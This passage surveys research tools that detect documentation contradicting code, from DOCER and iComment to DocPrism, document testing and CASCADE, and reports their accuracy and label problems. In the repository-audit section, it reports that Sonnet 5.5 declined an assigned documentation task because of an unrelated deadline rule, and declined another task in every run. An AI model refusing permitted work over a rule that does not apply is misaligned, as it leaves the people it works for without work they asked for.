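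Five templates were enough to express 97% of the 835 facts, which shows how repetitive statements about errors are. The result is weak evidence of how the templates would work in everyday use, because the researchers wrote them and filled them in themselves. They also chose a favorable subject. When they sampled 370 tests from three related libraries, 42% contained a fact worth documenting, and the documentation fully covered just over half of those. The judgments were also hard to reproduce. When two other researchers relabeled 50 of the tests, one matched the original labels on 31 and the other on 33.

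Four outside programmers also rated samples of the generated tests. They gave 74% the top score for readability, compared with 58% of the library's own tests. The study did not have anyone rate the generated sentences, on the grounds that a developer can easily reword a template. This is an important gap for documentation, because a method with many possible errors would get a long run of similar sentences. DScribe can merge some of them, as in "If the argument is negative or NaN, the method returns NaN."

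### Facts a script can look up

Some statements are so regular that a script can check them without running the program or understanding the sentence. For example, Python can list a function's parameters, so a script can detect that a docstring still describes `k` after a programmer has renamed it `n`. Similar checks work for other details, but each lets some false text through:

| Detail in the documentation | What a script compares it with | False text that still passes |
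|---|---|---|
| Parameter names and default values | The function's signature (the line that declares them) | A wrong explanation of a real parameter |
| File path | The project's files | A promise about what the file contains |
| Link | The server's response | A reference to a page that now covers another version |
| Count, such as "14 commands" | A new count | Wrong descriptions of the 14 commands |
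| Name of a function or setting | A search of the source code | A name that has changed its meaning |

Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy (2026) give an example of the first limitation in *DocSync*. If a retry delay changes from seconds to milliseconds but the parameter keeps its name, a check of names finds nothing wrong, and anyone who follows the old text will get a delay a thousandth as long as they intended. Their tool uses a model to rewrite outdated documentation and a critic to check the result against the code, but it doesn't yet run the examples in the text.

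*Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation* (Tan, Wagner and Treude, 2022) is the most thorough study of outdated names. Its tool, DOCER, extracts anything that looks like code from a project's README and wiki pages, such as text in backticks. It then counts exact matches in the source code from when someone last edited the document and in the current source code. If the count has dropped from at least one to zero, DOCER flags the name as outdated. In one project, a programmer renamed the function `prettyShow` to `showPortrayal`, but the README still used the old name. To avoid false alarms about file names, DOCER also counts a match if a file with that path exists.

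DOCER flagged at least one name as out of date in the documentation of 28.9% of the popular GitHub projects it could assess. Of the projects whose full history it analyzed, 82.3% had contained such a name at some time. The names it flagged in the current documents had been out of date for 4.7 years on average. The data are from 2022, before coding agents wrote much documentation.

These percentages include false alarms. The researchers reported outdated names to 15 Google projects, all of which had at least one case they had already confirmed by hand. Four projects agreed, four called the report a false positive, and seven had not replied. In one of the disputed cases, a setting had disappeared from the project's code, but users with several versions of Python installed still needed it. Release histories also cause false alarms because they are meant to mention deleted functions.

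In *Wait, wasn't that code here before?*, Tan, Wagner and Treude (2023) turned the method into a check that runs whenever someone proposes a change on GitHub. The check uses few resources and catches a deleted name before the change is merged, when the person who deleted it can still easily fix the documentation.

Counting exact matches for a name in the source code fails when the name disappears from one place but survives in others. Baek and colleagues describe a case in Linux where a programmer renamed one field from `mmap` to `mmap_prepare`, which made a line in a guide wrong. The word "mmap" remains common in the Linux source code, so the count would never fall to zero. The guide also used "mmap" correctly for a general operation, so someone has to work out which `mmap` each sentence refers to.

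READU uses language models for that step. One agent compares the documentation with the rest of the project. Another checks it against outside facts by requesting links and looking up packages in public registries. In the six projects, 75% of READU's alarms were correct, and each change cost less than a cent to check. Nobody knows how many errors it missed, because counting them would require a complete list of the errors in those changes. The researchers reported 66 of the errors to the projects, whose developers had confirmed 44 and fixed 26 by the time of publication. The Linux guide was among the documents the developers corrected.

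## Comparing text and code without running the program

A programmer who reads `mean_top` can see from its call to `sort` that the docstring's claim "Does not change xs" is false. A search for outdated names can't find this error, since every name in the docstring is correct. Researchers have tried to automate such reading since 2007, at first for a few kinds of sentence and later for any statement about a function. The approach also works on code that is hard to run, such as a disk controller driver.

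### Comments as rules

*iComment* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2007) started with comments about locks. A lock keeps two parts of a program from changing the same data at once, because only one part can hold it at a time and any other part that needs it has to wait. Some functions are safe only if the caller already holds a certain lock, and programmers often record this only in a comment. In Linux, the comment on `reset_hardware`, a function in a disk controller's driver, was "Caller must hold instance lock!" Another function in the driver called `reset_hardware` without taking the lock. The Linux developers confirmed and fixed the bug.

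iComment finds such cases in four steps:

1. It selects comments that contain a topic word, such as "lock", and a related word, such as "acquire".
2. A classifier trained on hand-labeled comments matches each comment to one of 12 templates, such as "*lock* must be claimed before entering *function*". The tool then fills in the names.
3. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, traces possible paths through the program and tracks whether the program holds the lock at each call.
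4. The tool counts how often the code follows the rule and how often it breaks it.

Keywords alone would not be enough for the second step. The comment "returns -EBUSY if a lock is held" contains the right words, but it describes a return value rather than a rule the caller must follow.

The counts also help decide whether the code or the comment is wrong. If the code follows a rule in, say, 80% of places, iComment reports the exceptions as likely bugs. If the code breaks the rule in most places, it reports a bad comment. It thus infers what the programmers intended from what most calls do, which is reasonable for a lock that many functions use. Counting wouldn't help with `mean_top`, because a single line of code contradicts the docstring and there are no other cases to compare it with.

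The tool extracted 1,832 rules from Linux, Apache, Mozilla and Wine and found 60 contradictions, which Tan and colleagues classified as 33 bugs and 27 bad comments. Developers had confirmed 19 of the 60 by publication. About 39% of the tool's alarms were false.

The 12 templates cover only locks and the order of function calls. Newer tools of this type use a language model to turn the sentence into a rule, but still compare that rule with the code by program analysis. According to Xu and colleagues, precision is above 95% for both RustC4, which checks statements about number ranges, list positions and empty collections in the language Rust, and MPChecker, which checks constraints that involve several parameters. The tradeoff is that these tools skip every sentence outside their patterns.

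### Labels from comment edits

A classifier that can check any sentence needs thousands of labeled examples, and labeling them by hand is slow. Xu and colleagues needed 5 to 15 minutes for each function, even with a tool pointing to the suspected error. In *Deep Just-In-Time Inconsistency Detection Between Comments and Source Code* (2020), Panthaplackel, Li and colleagues took their labels from the histories of Java projects instead. If a programmer changed a method and its comment together, the researchers assumed that the old comment would have been wrong about the new code, and labeled that pair inconsistent. If the programmer changed only the method, they labeled the pair consistent. After discarding enough consistent pairs to make the two groups equal, they had 40,688 examples from 1,518 projects.

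The histories also allowed them to compare two ways of using a checker. A post hoc checker examines existing text and sees only the current comment and code. A just-in-time checker runs when someone changes the code, and it also sees what changed. The researchers scored both by F1, the harmonic mean of precision *P* and recall *r*:

F1 = 2*P·r* / (*P* + *r*).

The three neural networks had an F1 of 0.66 or 0.67 in the post hoc setting and 0.77 or 0.78 in the just-in-time setting, where their input also included the change. Adding hand-designed features, such as the overlap between words in the comment and the code, raised the just-in-time scores to 0.80 or 0.81.

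The post hoc scores are worse than they look. Half of the test pairs were labeled "inconsistent", so a checker that flagged every pair would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The networks were 59 to 65% accurate, which is better than chance, but a simple just-in-time rule reached 70% by flagging any comment that contained a word the change removed from the code.

The code change is useful because it shows which part of the comment may now be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a programmer changed a method to return a set instead of an array, but the comment still described an array.

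However, just-in-time checking assumes that the comment was correct before the change. The false sentences in `mean_top` have been there since the docstring was written. If a programmer later edits the division, that edit provides no evidence that the sentence about `xs` is wrong. A newly generated docstring poses the same problem because it has no earlier, correct version. Just-in-time checkers are therefore suited to detecting documentation drift, while new text needs the harder post hoc check.

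### What the labels teach

Programmers edit comments for many reasons. In one case, a programmer changed a method and also corrected "interpretting" to "interpreting" in its comment, so the misspelled comment was labeled inconsistent with the code. Nothing in the code contradicts that comment, so a classifier can learn to match the label only by relying on something else, such as the misspelling. With enough examples like this, it learns to predict which comments a programmer would edit, whether or not they are false. An ordinary test doesn't expose the problem, because the test labels also come from edits.

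*CCISOLVER* (Zhong, Huo and colleagues, 2025) examined 600 of the pairs labeled inconsistent and found no contradiction in 274 of them (46%). Of these, 16 were corrected typos and 39 were changes of capitalization or wording. In the other 219, the programmer had added or removed information. For example, one programmer deleted "with the primary key" from a sentence about removing an account. A classifier trained on such pairs learns to treat comments as false when they could merely be more or less detailed.

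People also disagree about where to draw this line. Zhong and colleagues counted a comment as inconsistent when it mentioned only "a class and its superclasses" after the code had begun to search interfaces as well. Someone else might call that an omission. When Panthaplackel and colleagues checked labels by hand to build a clean test sample, they found errors in 26 to 28% of the inconsistent labels, according to Xu and colleagues. Different views of added information may explain some of these errors. Panthaplackel and colleagues also found errors in 8 to 12% of the consistent labels. This is unsurprising, since programmers sometimes forget to update comments, and the classifier is meant to find those outdated comments.

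Bad labels can lower a classifier's measured score as well as raise it. Panthaplackel and colleagues tested networks on the opening sentence of a comment, which summarizes what the method does. Their best networks had an F1 of 0.68 to 0.71 on the full test set, but 0.86 to 0.90 on 100 hand-checked examples.

### Cleaner labels and automatic repair

Zhong and colleagues first used simple rules to remove typo fixes and similar edits from the collection. Three language models then labeled whether the old comment in each remaining pair contradicted the new code, and the researchers kept the pairs that at least two models labeled as contradictions. The cleaned collection has 22,360 pairs.

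They used it to train CCISolver, which divides the work between two models. A small classifier checks every changed method, and a larger language model rewrites only the comments that the classifier flags. This took about 36% less time per case than using one large model for both tasks. Two of the researchers judged the rewritten comments for 150 cases, all of which needed a repair, and agreed that 98 (65%) were correct. Automatic repair assumes that the comment is wrong rather than the code.

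*Larger Is Not Always Better* (Nguyen, Bui and Nguyen, 2025) improved the detection of outdated comments by changing how code edits are represented in the classifier's input. The method, built on the small code model CodeT5+, tags each piece of code as added, deleted, replaced or kept, and lists the old and new code separately. A comment that fits the old code but not the new is probably out of date. Without this representation, F1 fell by about three points. The method outperformed three language models that had roughly 60 times as many parameters and that the researchers had also trained for the task.

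All the scores below are for just-in-time checking. DocChecker is an earlier classifier built on another small code model, and C4RLLaMA is a language model trained further to detect and rewrite inconsistent comments.

| Classifier | F1 with original labels | F1 with cleaned labels |
|---|---|---|
| DocChecker | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Panthaplackel and colleagues, best network | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| C4RLLaMA | 0.85 | 0.89 |
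| CCISolver | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 0.91 | 0.93 |

Every classifier scored higher with the cleaned labels, but better labels may not be the only reason. The voting also removed real inconsistencies that the three models failed to recognize, so the remaining cases are probably easier.

### From benchmark to real code

High scores on such collections may not carry over to ordinary documentation. Xu and colleagues ran C4RLLaMA post hoc on 500 documented Java methods from popular projects, and it flagged all of them as inconsistent. Because the model had been trained on separate parts of comments, they also split the documentation into parts, and it flagged 1,158 of the 1,159. Its precision was 8% in a hand-checked sample. The same model had a precision of 89% and a recall of 87% on the collection from project histories.

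Part of the drop in precision occurs because the base rate is 50% in the collection and much lower in real projects. But at a base rate of 11%, with the same recall and specificity, precision would have fallen only to about 50%, and the model would have flagged about a fifth of the methods.

Xu and colleagues suspect that the way the collection was built caused the problem. Each of its inconsistent examples joins an old comment to newer code, a combination that never existed in any project. This can't be the whole explanation, because the consistent examples are real combinations. A model that had only learned to recognize the artificial ones should not have flagged the real methods. The model may have reacted to a superficial difference, such as how the text was formatted, but its alarms would have been useless to a developer whatever the cause.

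### Asking a language model directly

Current language models can compare text with code without special training, and DocPrism, the tool by Xu and colleagues, relies on this. Their first attempts failed because the model flagged nearly every function as inconsistent with its documentation. With ordinary prompts, Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, flagged 90 to 97% of 1,991 functions from 20 projects, and GPT-4.1 flagged 82 to 91%.

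The main reason is that documentation is shorter than code, so a model can always find a detail that the text omits. On the 52 functions that the researchers had labeled in advance, 72% of the findings from the simplest prompt were such omissions. Instructing the model not to report omissions reduced their share to between 28% and 48%, but the model still flagged nearly every function.

DocPrism lets the model report omissions and then throws them away. The prompt includes a form, which the model fills in from top to bottom:

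1. A summary of the documentation and a summary of the code.
2. Whether the documentation describes anything that the code doesn't do, with details.
3. Whether the code correctly does what the documentation describes, with details.
4. Whether the documentation leaves out any of the code, with details.

A script then deletes the answers about omissions. For `mean_top`, a perfect model would separately report the missing ValueError, the reordered list and the undocumented ZeroDivisionError, and the script would delete only the last answer.

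The design of the form affects how many functions get flagged. In two other versions, the model listed all its findings together and labeled each by type, and the script deleted those labeled as omissions. These versions flagged 39% and 48% of the 52 functions, compared with 14% for DocPrism, partly because the model labeled many omissions as contradictions. The researchers suggest that answering a narrow question placed directly before the answer is easier for a model than applying definitions from earlier in a prompt.

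Xu and colleagues report that the flag rate improved from 98% to 14% and F1 from 0.22 to 0.77. The 98% and the 0.22 come from different prompts, although both prompts performed about equally badly. All four figures depend on the six faulty functions in the small set.

The larger set gives more reliable figures for false alarms. DocPrism flagged 337 of the 1,991 functions, and the researchers confirmed an error in 211, a precision of 63%. About half of the false alarms came from faulty reasoning, and about a third from missing information about other functions. For example, one function was documented as printing "the bug information", and its code printed the result of a function called `info()`. The model had no information about what `info()` returned, so it reported an inconsistency.

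The 211 confirmed functions make up 11% of the set, which the researchers call a lower bound because they did not examine the functions that DocPrism passed. This holds only if their judgments were right. One person decided most cases, though two researchers who independently labeled 200 of the flagged functions reached substantial agreement. One of their examples, from the Python library pandas, is debatable. The docstring of `set_test_mode` describes storing a value after each successful use of a calculation tool, but the function only switches on a mode and clears a list. Other code that checks the mode may well do the storing.

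Language models also flag many accurate descriptions of code changes as wrong. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models on accurate commit messages, the short descriptions that programmers save with each change, and on messages into which a language model had inserted errors. On average, the models caught 86% of the faulty messages but also flagged 36% of the accurate ones. If these rates held for pull requests by coding agents, and 2.3% of those had clearly mismatched descriptions, only about 5% of the flagged descriptions would be mismatched. The models were best at spotting errors that they could check against the change itself, such as a wrong file path. They had the most trouble with false statements about a change's purpose, which often can't be determined from the code.

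### Scoring a summary sentence by sentence

A yes-or-no verdict on a long description gives little idea of how much of it is wrong. ReFEree, the tool by Bae and colleagues, produces a score instead:

1. It splits the description into sentences.
2. It finds the functions, classes and variables that the code depends on and fetches their definitions from elsewhere in the project. It doesn't go on to fetch what those definitions depend on, because too much extra code can distract the model.
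3. A language model judges each sentence on four criteria: whether it gives a wrong name, gives a wrong type of data, misdescribes what the code does, or contains material that is irrelevant or that the code can't confirm.
4. A sentence gets 1 point for each criterion on which the model finds no fault, and otherwise 0. The score is the average of all these points.

For a description with *n* sentences, the score is therefore

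score = (points received) / 4*n*.

The second step deals with the kind of false alarm that `info()` caused in DocPrism. With the fetched definitions, the tool's correlation with human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, was 0.46 for Python and 0.48 for Java. Without them it was 0.40 and 0.44, close to the best of the other methods that use a language model as a judge, which reached 0.40 and 0.41. Older measures that count the words a summary shares with a human-written one had correlations near zero for Python. Kang and colleagues likewise found that nine existing measures did not track the accuracy of comments.

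A correlation below 0.5 is too weak to rely on for a single description, even though the test conditions were favorable. ChatGPT wrote the summaries and was told to include errors matching the patterns that the four criteria cover. The human ratings also depended partly on language models, because three models proposed each rating before people corrected it.

Averaging also makes serious errors look small. The docstring of `mean_top` has three sentences, two of them false. If each false sentence fails only the criterion about what the code does, the docstring receives 10 of 12 points, a score of 0.83. A longer docstring with the same two errors would score higher, so a writer could raise the score by adding true but trivial sentences. The score can help rank summaries, but it shows that a summary is faithful only if it is exactly 1 and the model has made no mistakes. The judgments on single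 sentences are more useful because they show a reader which sentences to check.

### Auditing a whole repository

A statement can also contradict a file far from the one it appears in. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) tested whether current models find such statements in a repository, which holds a project's files and their past versions. This repository contained the author's own notes and Python scripts for a job search, language study and personal administration, and three AI agent tools edited it daily. Over six weeks, the author recorded 118 failures by the agents. Outdated documentation was the most common kind, with 48 cases. Two full audits on a single day found 35 of those 48.

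For the test, the author restored the repository to its state just before a batch of corrections. It then contained 47 statements known to be out of date, and the author added 20 errors. Three Claude models each audited the documentation three times. They could read the files and their history but not change anything.

| Model | Real outdated statements found | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
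| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 26.2% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49.6% | 80.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.1% | 83.3% |

A single audit by Sonnet, the best model on real errors, found about half of them, and its three audits together found 30 of the 47. Twelve statements went undetected in all nine audits. Opus may have done worse than Sonnet because it left the reading of files to Haiku, but the author did not test this.

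False alarms were rare, with precision of at least 0.93 in every audit, and the models also found nine outdated statements that the author had missed. In the DocPrism experiments, by contrast, flag rates were above 90%. Newer models may be less likely to flag omissions, but the material also differed, and nobody has repeated the DocPrism experiments with these models.

The models found planted errors far more often than real ones, so tests that rely on planted errors, such as those of ReFEree and the commit-message checkers, may overstate how many real errors a checker would catch. The true gap may be wider, since 22 of the 47 real statements were listed only because a language model had found them in an earlier audit.

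The success rate also depended on the kind of error:

| Planted error | Number planted | Found in nine audits |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong time for a scheduled job | 3 | 27 of 27 |
| Outdated name | 3 | 25 of 27 |
| Path to a missing file | 6 | 43 of 54 |
| Altered rule | 1 | 7 of 9 |
| Wrong count | 4 | 26 of 36 |
| Wrong description of what a script does | 2 | 6 of 18 |
| Outdated deadline | 1 | 3 of 9 |

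The models did well on schedules, names, paths and counts, most of which an ordinary script could also check. They found wrong descriptions of a script's behavior, which no simple lookup can catch, in only a third of cases, though this is a weak estimate because it rests on two planted errors. Among the real statements, the models found at least once 30 of the 37 that contradicted another current file, but only 2 of the 5 that they could have recognized only from the repository's history.

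In another experiment, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recreated five past failures in copies of the repository, with and without the measure meant to prevent each one. In one failure, whenever an agent added a "skill", a file of instructions for a certain task, the skill counts elsewhere in the documentation became wrong. Without a check, Sonnet 5.5 left at least one wrong count in each of three runs. In the other copy, a script compared the counts with the files and blocked the change from being saved until they matched. Sonnet then corrected every count in the two runs it completed. In a third run, it declined the task because of an unrelated rule about approaching deadlines.

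Sonnet declined one of the other four tasks every time. In the remaining three, the old failure did not occur even without the preventive measure. For example, Sonnet no longer quoted a decision that a later note had reversed, although the copy lacked the rule against doing so. That rule seems unnecessary with a better model, but the check on counts still seems necessary.

These results come from one repository, whose owner also designed the experiments, and from at most three runs per condition. The difference between three failures in three runs and none in two could easily be chance (*p* = 0.10). The daily records support the value of such checks but also show that they are narrow, since outdated documentation of a different kind appeared one to nine days after each new check.

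## Turning statements in the text into tests

A sentence such as "Raises ValueError if k exceeds the length of xs" contains most of a test. The condition shows which inputs to try, and the rest gives the expected result. Someone who has never seen the code of `mean_top` could write the test from this sentence alone, and the test would fail.

Such a test doesn't require the author to have written an example. It can also expose errors that are hard to see in the code, because running a function also runs everything it calls. The difficulty is generating the test from the sentence automatically. Early tools used fixed rules that covered a few kinds of sentence. Newer ones use language models, which can try to write a test for almost any sentence but sometimes get its meaning wrong.

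### Rules about null

In Java, `null` means that a variable refers to no object. Passing it to a method that needs an object often causes a crash, so programmers tend to document how a method handles it. They usually do this in Javadoc, Java's standard format for documentation comments, which has separate tags for parameters (`@param`), return values (`@return`) and exceptions (`@throws`).

In *@tComment* (2012), Tan, Marinov and colleagues turned such comments into tests. Their tool applies three rules to any tag that contains the word "null":

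- If a parameter's description has a negation such as "not" or "never" within three words of "null", the method should throw some exception when that parameter is null.
- If there is no negation nearby, the method should run normally.
- If an exception's description mentions null and names a parameter, the method should throw that particular exception.

The tool then runs a modified version of Randoop, which generates random sequences of method calls, and compares the results with the rules. Randoop on its own reports only calls that end in an unexpected exception, so it misses calls that finish normally when the documentation says they should throw an exception. In the date library JodaTime, for example, the comment on one parameter of `setPeriod` was "the chronology to use, not null". A generated test passed null, and the method finished without an error. The developers corrected the comment.

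The tool flagged 68 tests across seven projects; 29 showed real inconsistencies and 39 were false alarms. It was much more accurate for missing exceptions (22 of 30 alarms were correct) than for unexpected ones (4 of 34). A method can throw an exception for many reasons, such as a null stored by an earlier call in the same sequence. Tan and colleagues reported 16 of the inconsistencies to the developers, who had fixed five by publication, one in the code and four in the comments.

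In hand-checked samples, the tool interpreted at least 97% of the comment tags in each project correctly, though it misread "if non-null" in one description as a ban on null. The random testing was a bigger limitation, since it exercised only 433 of the 2,479 rules the tool had extracted. Randoop chose its inputs without regard to the rules, so for many rules it never passed null where the rule applied.

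"Not null" is also ambiguous. It can be a promise that the method will reject null, or a warning that callers must not pass null, with no guarantee of what the method does if they do. The tool always treated it as a promise. This suits libraries, where callers can't be relied on to pass valid arguments, but it would cause false alarms in programs where the phrase was meant as a warning.

### From tags to conditions

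Blasi, Goffi and colleagues (2018), in *Translating Code Comments to Procedure Specifications*, extended the idea beyond null. Their tool, Jdoctor, rewrites the text of a tag as a full sentence and uses a grammar parser to find its subjects and predicates. It then matches nouns to variables and verbs to methods, and combines them into a condition that Java can evaluate. These are three of its translations:

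| Text in the tag | Condition |
|---|---|
| `fpp` "must be positive and less than 1.0" | `fpp > 0 && fpp < 1.0` |
| NullPointerException "if vertex is not found in the graph" | If `contains(vertex)` is false, the method throws NullPointerException |
| "true if this graph did not already contain the specified edge" | If `containsEdge` is false for that edge, the result is true |

The second translation requires Jdoctor to recognize that "found in" means roughly the same as the method name `contains`.

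Jdoctor treats restrictions on parameters as conditions the caller must meet. If a test breaks one, the call is invalid and its result is ignored. This avoids false alarms, but it also hides restrictions that the documentation states and the code doesn't have. If the documentation of `mean_top` wrongly required `k` to be below 100, the tests would never show that 100 works.

Jdoctor translated text into conditions with a precision of 92% and a recall of 83%. These figures don't measure how well it finds wrong documentation. When Randoop was given the conditions, its tests raised fewer false alarms and revealed more defects. Jdoctor is still used as a component of JUDOT, the test generator in *Automated Test Generation from Program Documentation Encoded in Code Comments* (2025), which starts from Jdoctor's conditions.

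Both early tools ignore text outside the tags. In a Java version of `mean_top`, the sentence about ValueError would go in a `@throws` tag, where Jdoctor could translate it. The statement "Does not change xs" would probably be in the free text above the tags, so no tool of this kind would test it.

### Hiding the code from the model

A language model can write tests for free text too. Kang and colleagues, whose survey counted errors in generated comments, also built a checker for them and called the method document testing. It has five steps:

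1. The tool collects the comment, the method's name and parameters, the class's name and constructors (the code that creates its objects), and an existing test to imitate. It leaves out the code inside the method.
2. A language model lists the testable statements in the comment, each in the form "WHEN [condition], THEN the method does [behavior]".
3. The model writes three tests for each statement, ideally with different inputs.
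4. The tool adds the tests to the project and runs them, ignoring any that don't compile.
5. It turns the numbers of passes and failures into a score for the comment.

The first step matters because a model that sees the code may write tests that match what the code does, and those tests would pass even if the comment were false.

One generated comment for a table of values in the charting library JFreeChart said that a method returns null if it doesn't recognize a column's name. The model wrote a test that called the method with the column name "UnknownCol" and expected null. The method threw an UnknownKeyException instead, so the test failed and showed which statement was wrong.

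How suitable a statement is for turning into a test depends on how it is written. *Doc2OracLL* (2024) examined cases in which a Javadoc comment had helped a model write the correct expected result. Some of these comments stated the return value, some explained what the method should do, and others described both the parameters and the result. A few gave only a general description.

### What a failed test is worth

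A test can fail even though the comment is accurate. In one of Kang and colleagues' examples, the tests needed a file that didn't exist, so nearly all of them failed. In another, the comment described a method as deprecated, meaning that programmers should stop using it because a later version may remove it. Based on that comment, the model generated a test that would pass only if calling the method had no effect. The method still worked, so the test failed.

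Kang and colleagues therefore treat each result as a piece of evidence. Let *p*₁ be the probability that a test passes if the comment is accurate, and *p*₂ the probability that it passes if the comment is inaccurate. The method needs *p*₁ to be larger than *p*₂, but neither has to be close to 1 or 0. The odds that a comment is accurate are the probability that it is accurate divided by the probability that it isn't. If the test results are independent of each other, Bayes' rule gives the odds after *n* passes and *m* failures:

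posterior odds = prior odds × (*p*₁ / *p*₂)ⁿ × ((1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₂))ᵐ.

Suppose that 80% of comments are accurate, so the prior odds are 4, and that *p*₁ is 0.8 and *p*₂ is 0.5. Each passed test multiplies the odds by 1.6, and each failed test multiplies them by 0.4. After four passes and one failure, the odds are 4 × 1.6⁴ × 0.4, or about 10.5, which is a probability of 0.91. The comment is more likely to be accurate than it was before testing, despite the failed test.

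The prior odds are the same for every comment, so they don't affect the ranking. Taking logarithms of the formula and dividing by log(*p*₁ / *p*₂) leaves a simple score:

score = *n* − *w·m*, where *w* = −log((1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₂)) / log(*p*₁ / *p*₂).

In the example, *w* is about 1.95, so one failure cancels about two passes. The paper prints the fraction for *w* upside down, which would give 0.51 and make a failure count for about half a pass. The mistake doesn't affect the experiments, because Kang and colleagues tried a range of weights instead of calculating one.

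The best weights were above 10, which is hard to reconcile with the formula. In the formula, *w* is always less than *p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁), so a weight of 10 would require more than 91% of the tests of accurate comments to pass. Tests written by models usually do much worse. In *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026), Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis generated tests for six Java projects and found that nearly 20% didn't compile and almost 43% didn't pass. They generated the tests from code rather than comments, using models that are now old (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3).

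Kang and colleagues suggest that the high weight reflects how they labeled the comments. A comment with five true statements and one false one counted as inaccurate, but most of its tests would still pass. Passing tests are therefore weak evidence that a comment is free of errors, while even a few failures can be informative. The formula doesn't account for this, because it gives every test of an inaccurate comment the same lower chance of passing.

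The assumption that results are independent is also doubtful. If the model misreads a statement, all three tests of it can fail for the same reason. In the example above, one failure lowers the probability that the comment is accurate from 0.8 to 0.62, and three failures lower it to 0.20, even if all three come from a single misreading. Scoring each statement separately would reduce both problems.

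### Results of document testing

Kang and colleagues tested the method on 141 comments by GPT-3.5 that they could label without doubt. GPT-3.5 also wrote the tests. They first applied nine existing measures to the same comments: the classifier by Panthaplackel and colleagues, DocChecker, two ways of asking GPT-3.5 directly, a detector of false chatbot answers, and four scores based on the similarity of texts or of text and code. None was statistically significantly related to accuracy (the smallest *p*-value was 0.16). A sample of this size could miss a weak relationship, but it would probably have revealed one strong enough to make a measure useful for filtering comments.

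The share of tests that passed differed between accurate and inaccurate comments (*p* = 0.002). Kang and colleagues then left out comments whose only errors concerned intentions or references to other code, which tests rarely expose. For the rest, they calculated the ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen accurate comment has a higher share of passing tests than a randomly chosen inaccurate one. Document testing scored 0.67, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

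One of the nine measures, a similarity score from the code model CodeBERT, also seemed to do well by this standard. But on comments by another model, StarCoder, it scored 0.35, worse than guessing, while document testing scored 0.63.

An ROC-AUC of 0.67 is too low for an effective filter. With one possible cutoff, the score removed 46% of the inaccurate comments and kept 72% of the accurate ones. Out of 100 comments, 20 of them wrong, this filter would leave:

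| | Before | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 80 | 22.4 | 57.6 |
| Inaccurate | 20 | 9.2 | 10.8 |
| Share inaccurate | 20% | 29% | 15.8% |

The filter lowers the error rate by only about four percentage points and discards more than two accurate comments for each inaccurate one. The failed tests are probably more useful than the score. A developer who sees the test for "UnknownCol" can check the statement in a minute, whereas a low score doesn't show what might be wrong.

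### A second program as a check on the tests

*CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish failures caused by a wrong description from failures caused by a bad test. It has the model write its own version of the function from the documentation, then runs the same tests on that version and the original.

Their main example is `startsWithAny`, a method in the Java library Apache Commons Lang that checks whether a text begins with any of several prefixes. According to its documentation, the check was case-insensitive, so "HELLO World!" should match the prefix "hell", but the actual check was case-sensitive. The mistake was hard to find by reading because `startsWithAny` calls another method, `startsWith`, to do the comparison. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 mini whether the text and code were inconsistent, it usually answered no. The developers later fixed the documentation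 by changing one word.

CASCADE checks such a method as follows:

1. A language model lists the behaviors in the documentation and writes a test for each. It sees the rest of the class but is supposed to take the expected results from the text.
2. The tool runs the tests on the real code. If they all pass, or if they still don't compile after three attempts at repair, it raises no alarm.
3. If at least one test fails, the model gets the class with the method's code removed and writes that code again from the documentation.
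4. The tool runs all the tests on the new code.

It raises an alarm only if at least one test fails on the real code and passes on the new code, and no test does the reverse. The possible outcomes for `startsWithAny` look like this:

| Test | Real code | New code | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "HELLO World!" should match "hell" | Fails | Passes | Evidence of an inconsistency |
| "Hello" should match "He" | Passes | Passes | None |
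| "Hello World!" should not match "Hello" or "world", because the model thinks that every prefix must match | Fails | Fails | The test is probably wrong |
| "Hello" should not match "a", but the new code always returns true | Passes | Fails | The new code is probably wrong, so no alarm |

The last rule can also suppress a correct alarm. The paper's example of a misread test expects "Hello world!" not to match "h", "he" or "world". Kiecker and colleagues write that this test fails on the real code, but it would pass because the real code is case-sensitive. The new code would ignore case and fail the test, so this single bad test would stop CASCADE from reporting the real error.

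The method should work well on `mean_top`. One test would pass `k` = 5 and expect a ValueError, and another would check that `[3, 1, 2]` keeps its order. Both tests would fail on the real code but pass on a function written from the docstring, which would check `k` and sort a copy of the list.

This comparison depends on the tests and the new code not sharing a mistake, but the same model writes both. When the researchers examined CASCADE's false alarms on their test data, they found that the documentation had left something unspecified and the model had made the same wrong assumption in both the tests and the code.

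### Results on errors that developers corrected

To evaluate CASCADE, Kiecker and colleagues collected real documentation errors. They read 4,474 past changes that mentioned Javadoc and looked for ones in which developers had corrected a false description without touching the code. They found 107 methods corrected this way and got 71 to run. For each of the 71, they kept both the faulty and the corrected documentation. They added 743 other methods from the same classes, whose documentation the developers had left alone. Together with the 71 corrected versions, these made 814 consistent pairs of code and documentation, though some of the added pairs may contain errors that nobody had noticed.

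On the 71 faulty and 71 corrected versions, CASCADE found 15 errors, missed 56 and raised two false alarms, which gives a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.21. The table compares it with other detectors, including several that also used GPT-4.1 mini. The table gives precision for a set in which half the pairs are inconsistent and for one in which a tenth are.

| Detector | Recall | Precision, half inconsistent | Precision, a tenth inconsistent |
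|---|---|---|---|
| CASCADE | 0.21 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, asked once with the whole class | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, at least three of four answers | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| C4RLLaMA, line by line | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| DocChecker, line by line | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Flagging everything | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

DocChecker did no better than flagging everything. When it caught a faulty version of a method, it always flagged the corrected version too, so it wasn't responding to the errors. CASCADE stopped flagging about 13 of the 15 methods it had caught once the documentation was correct.

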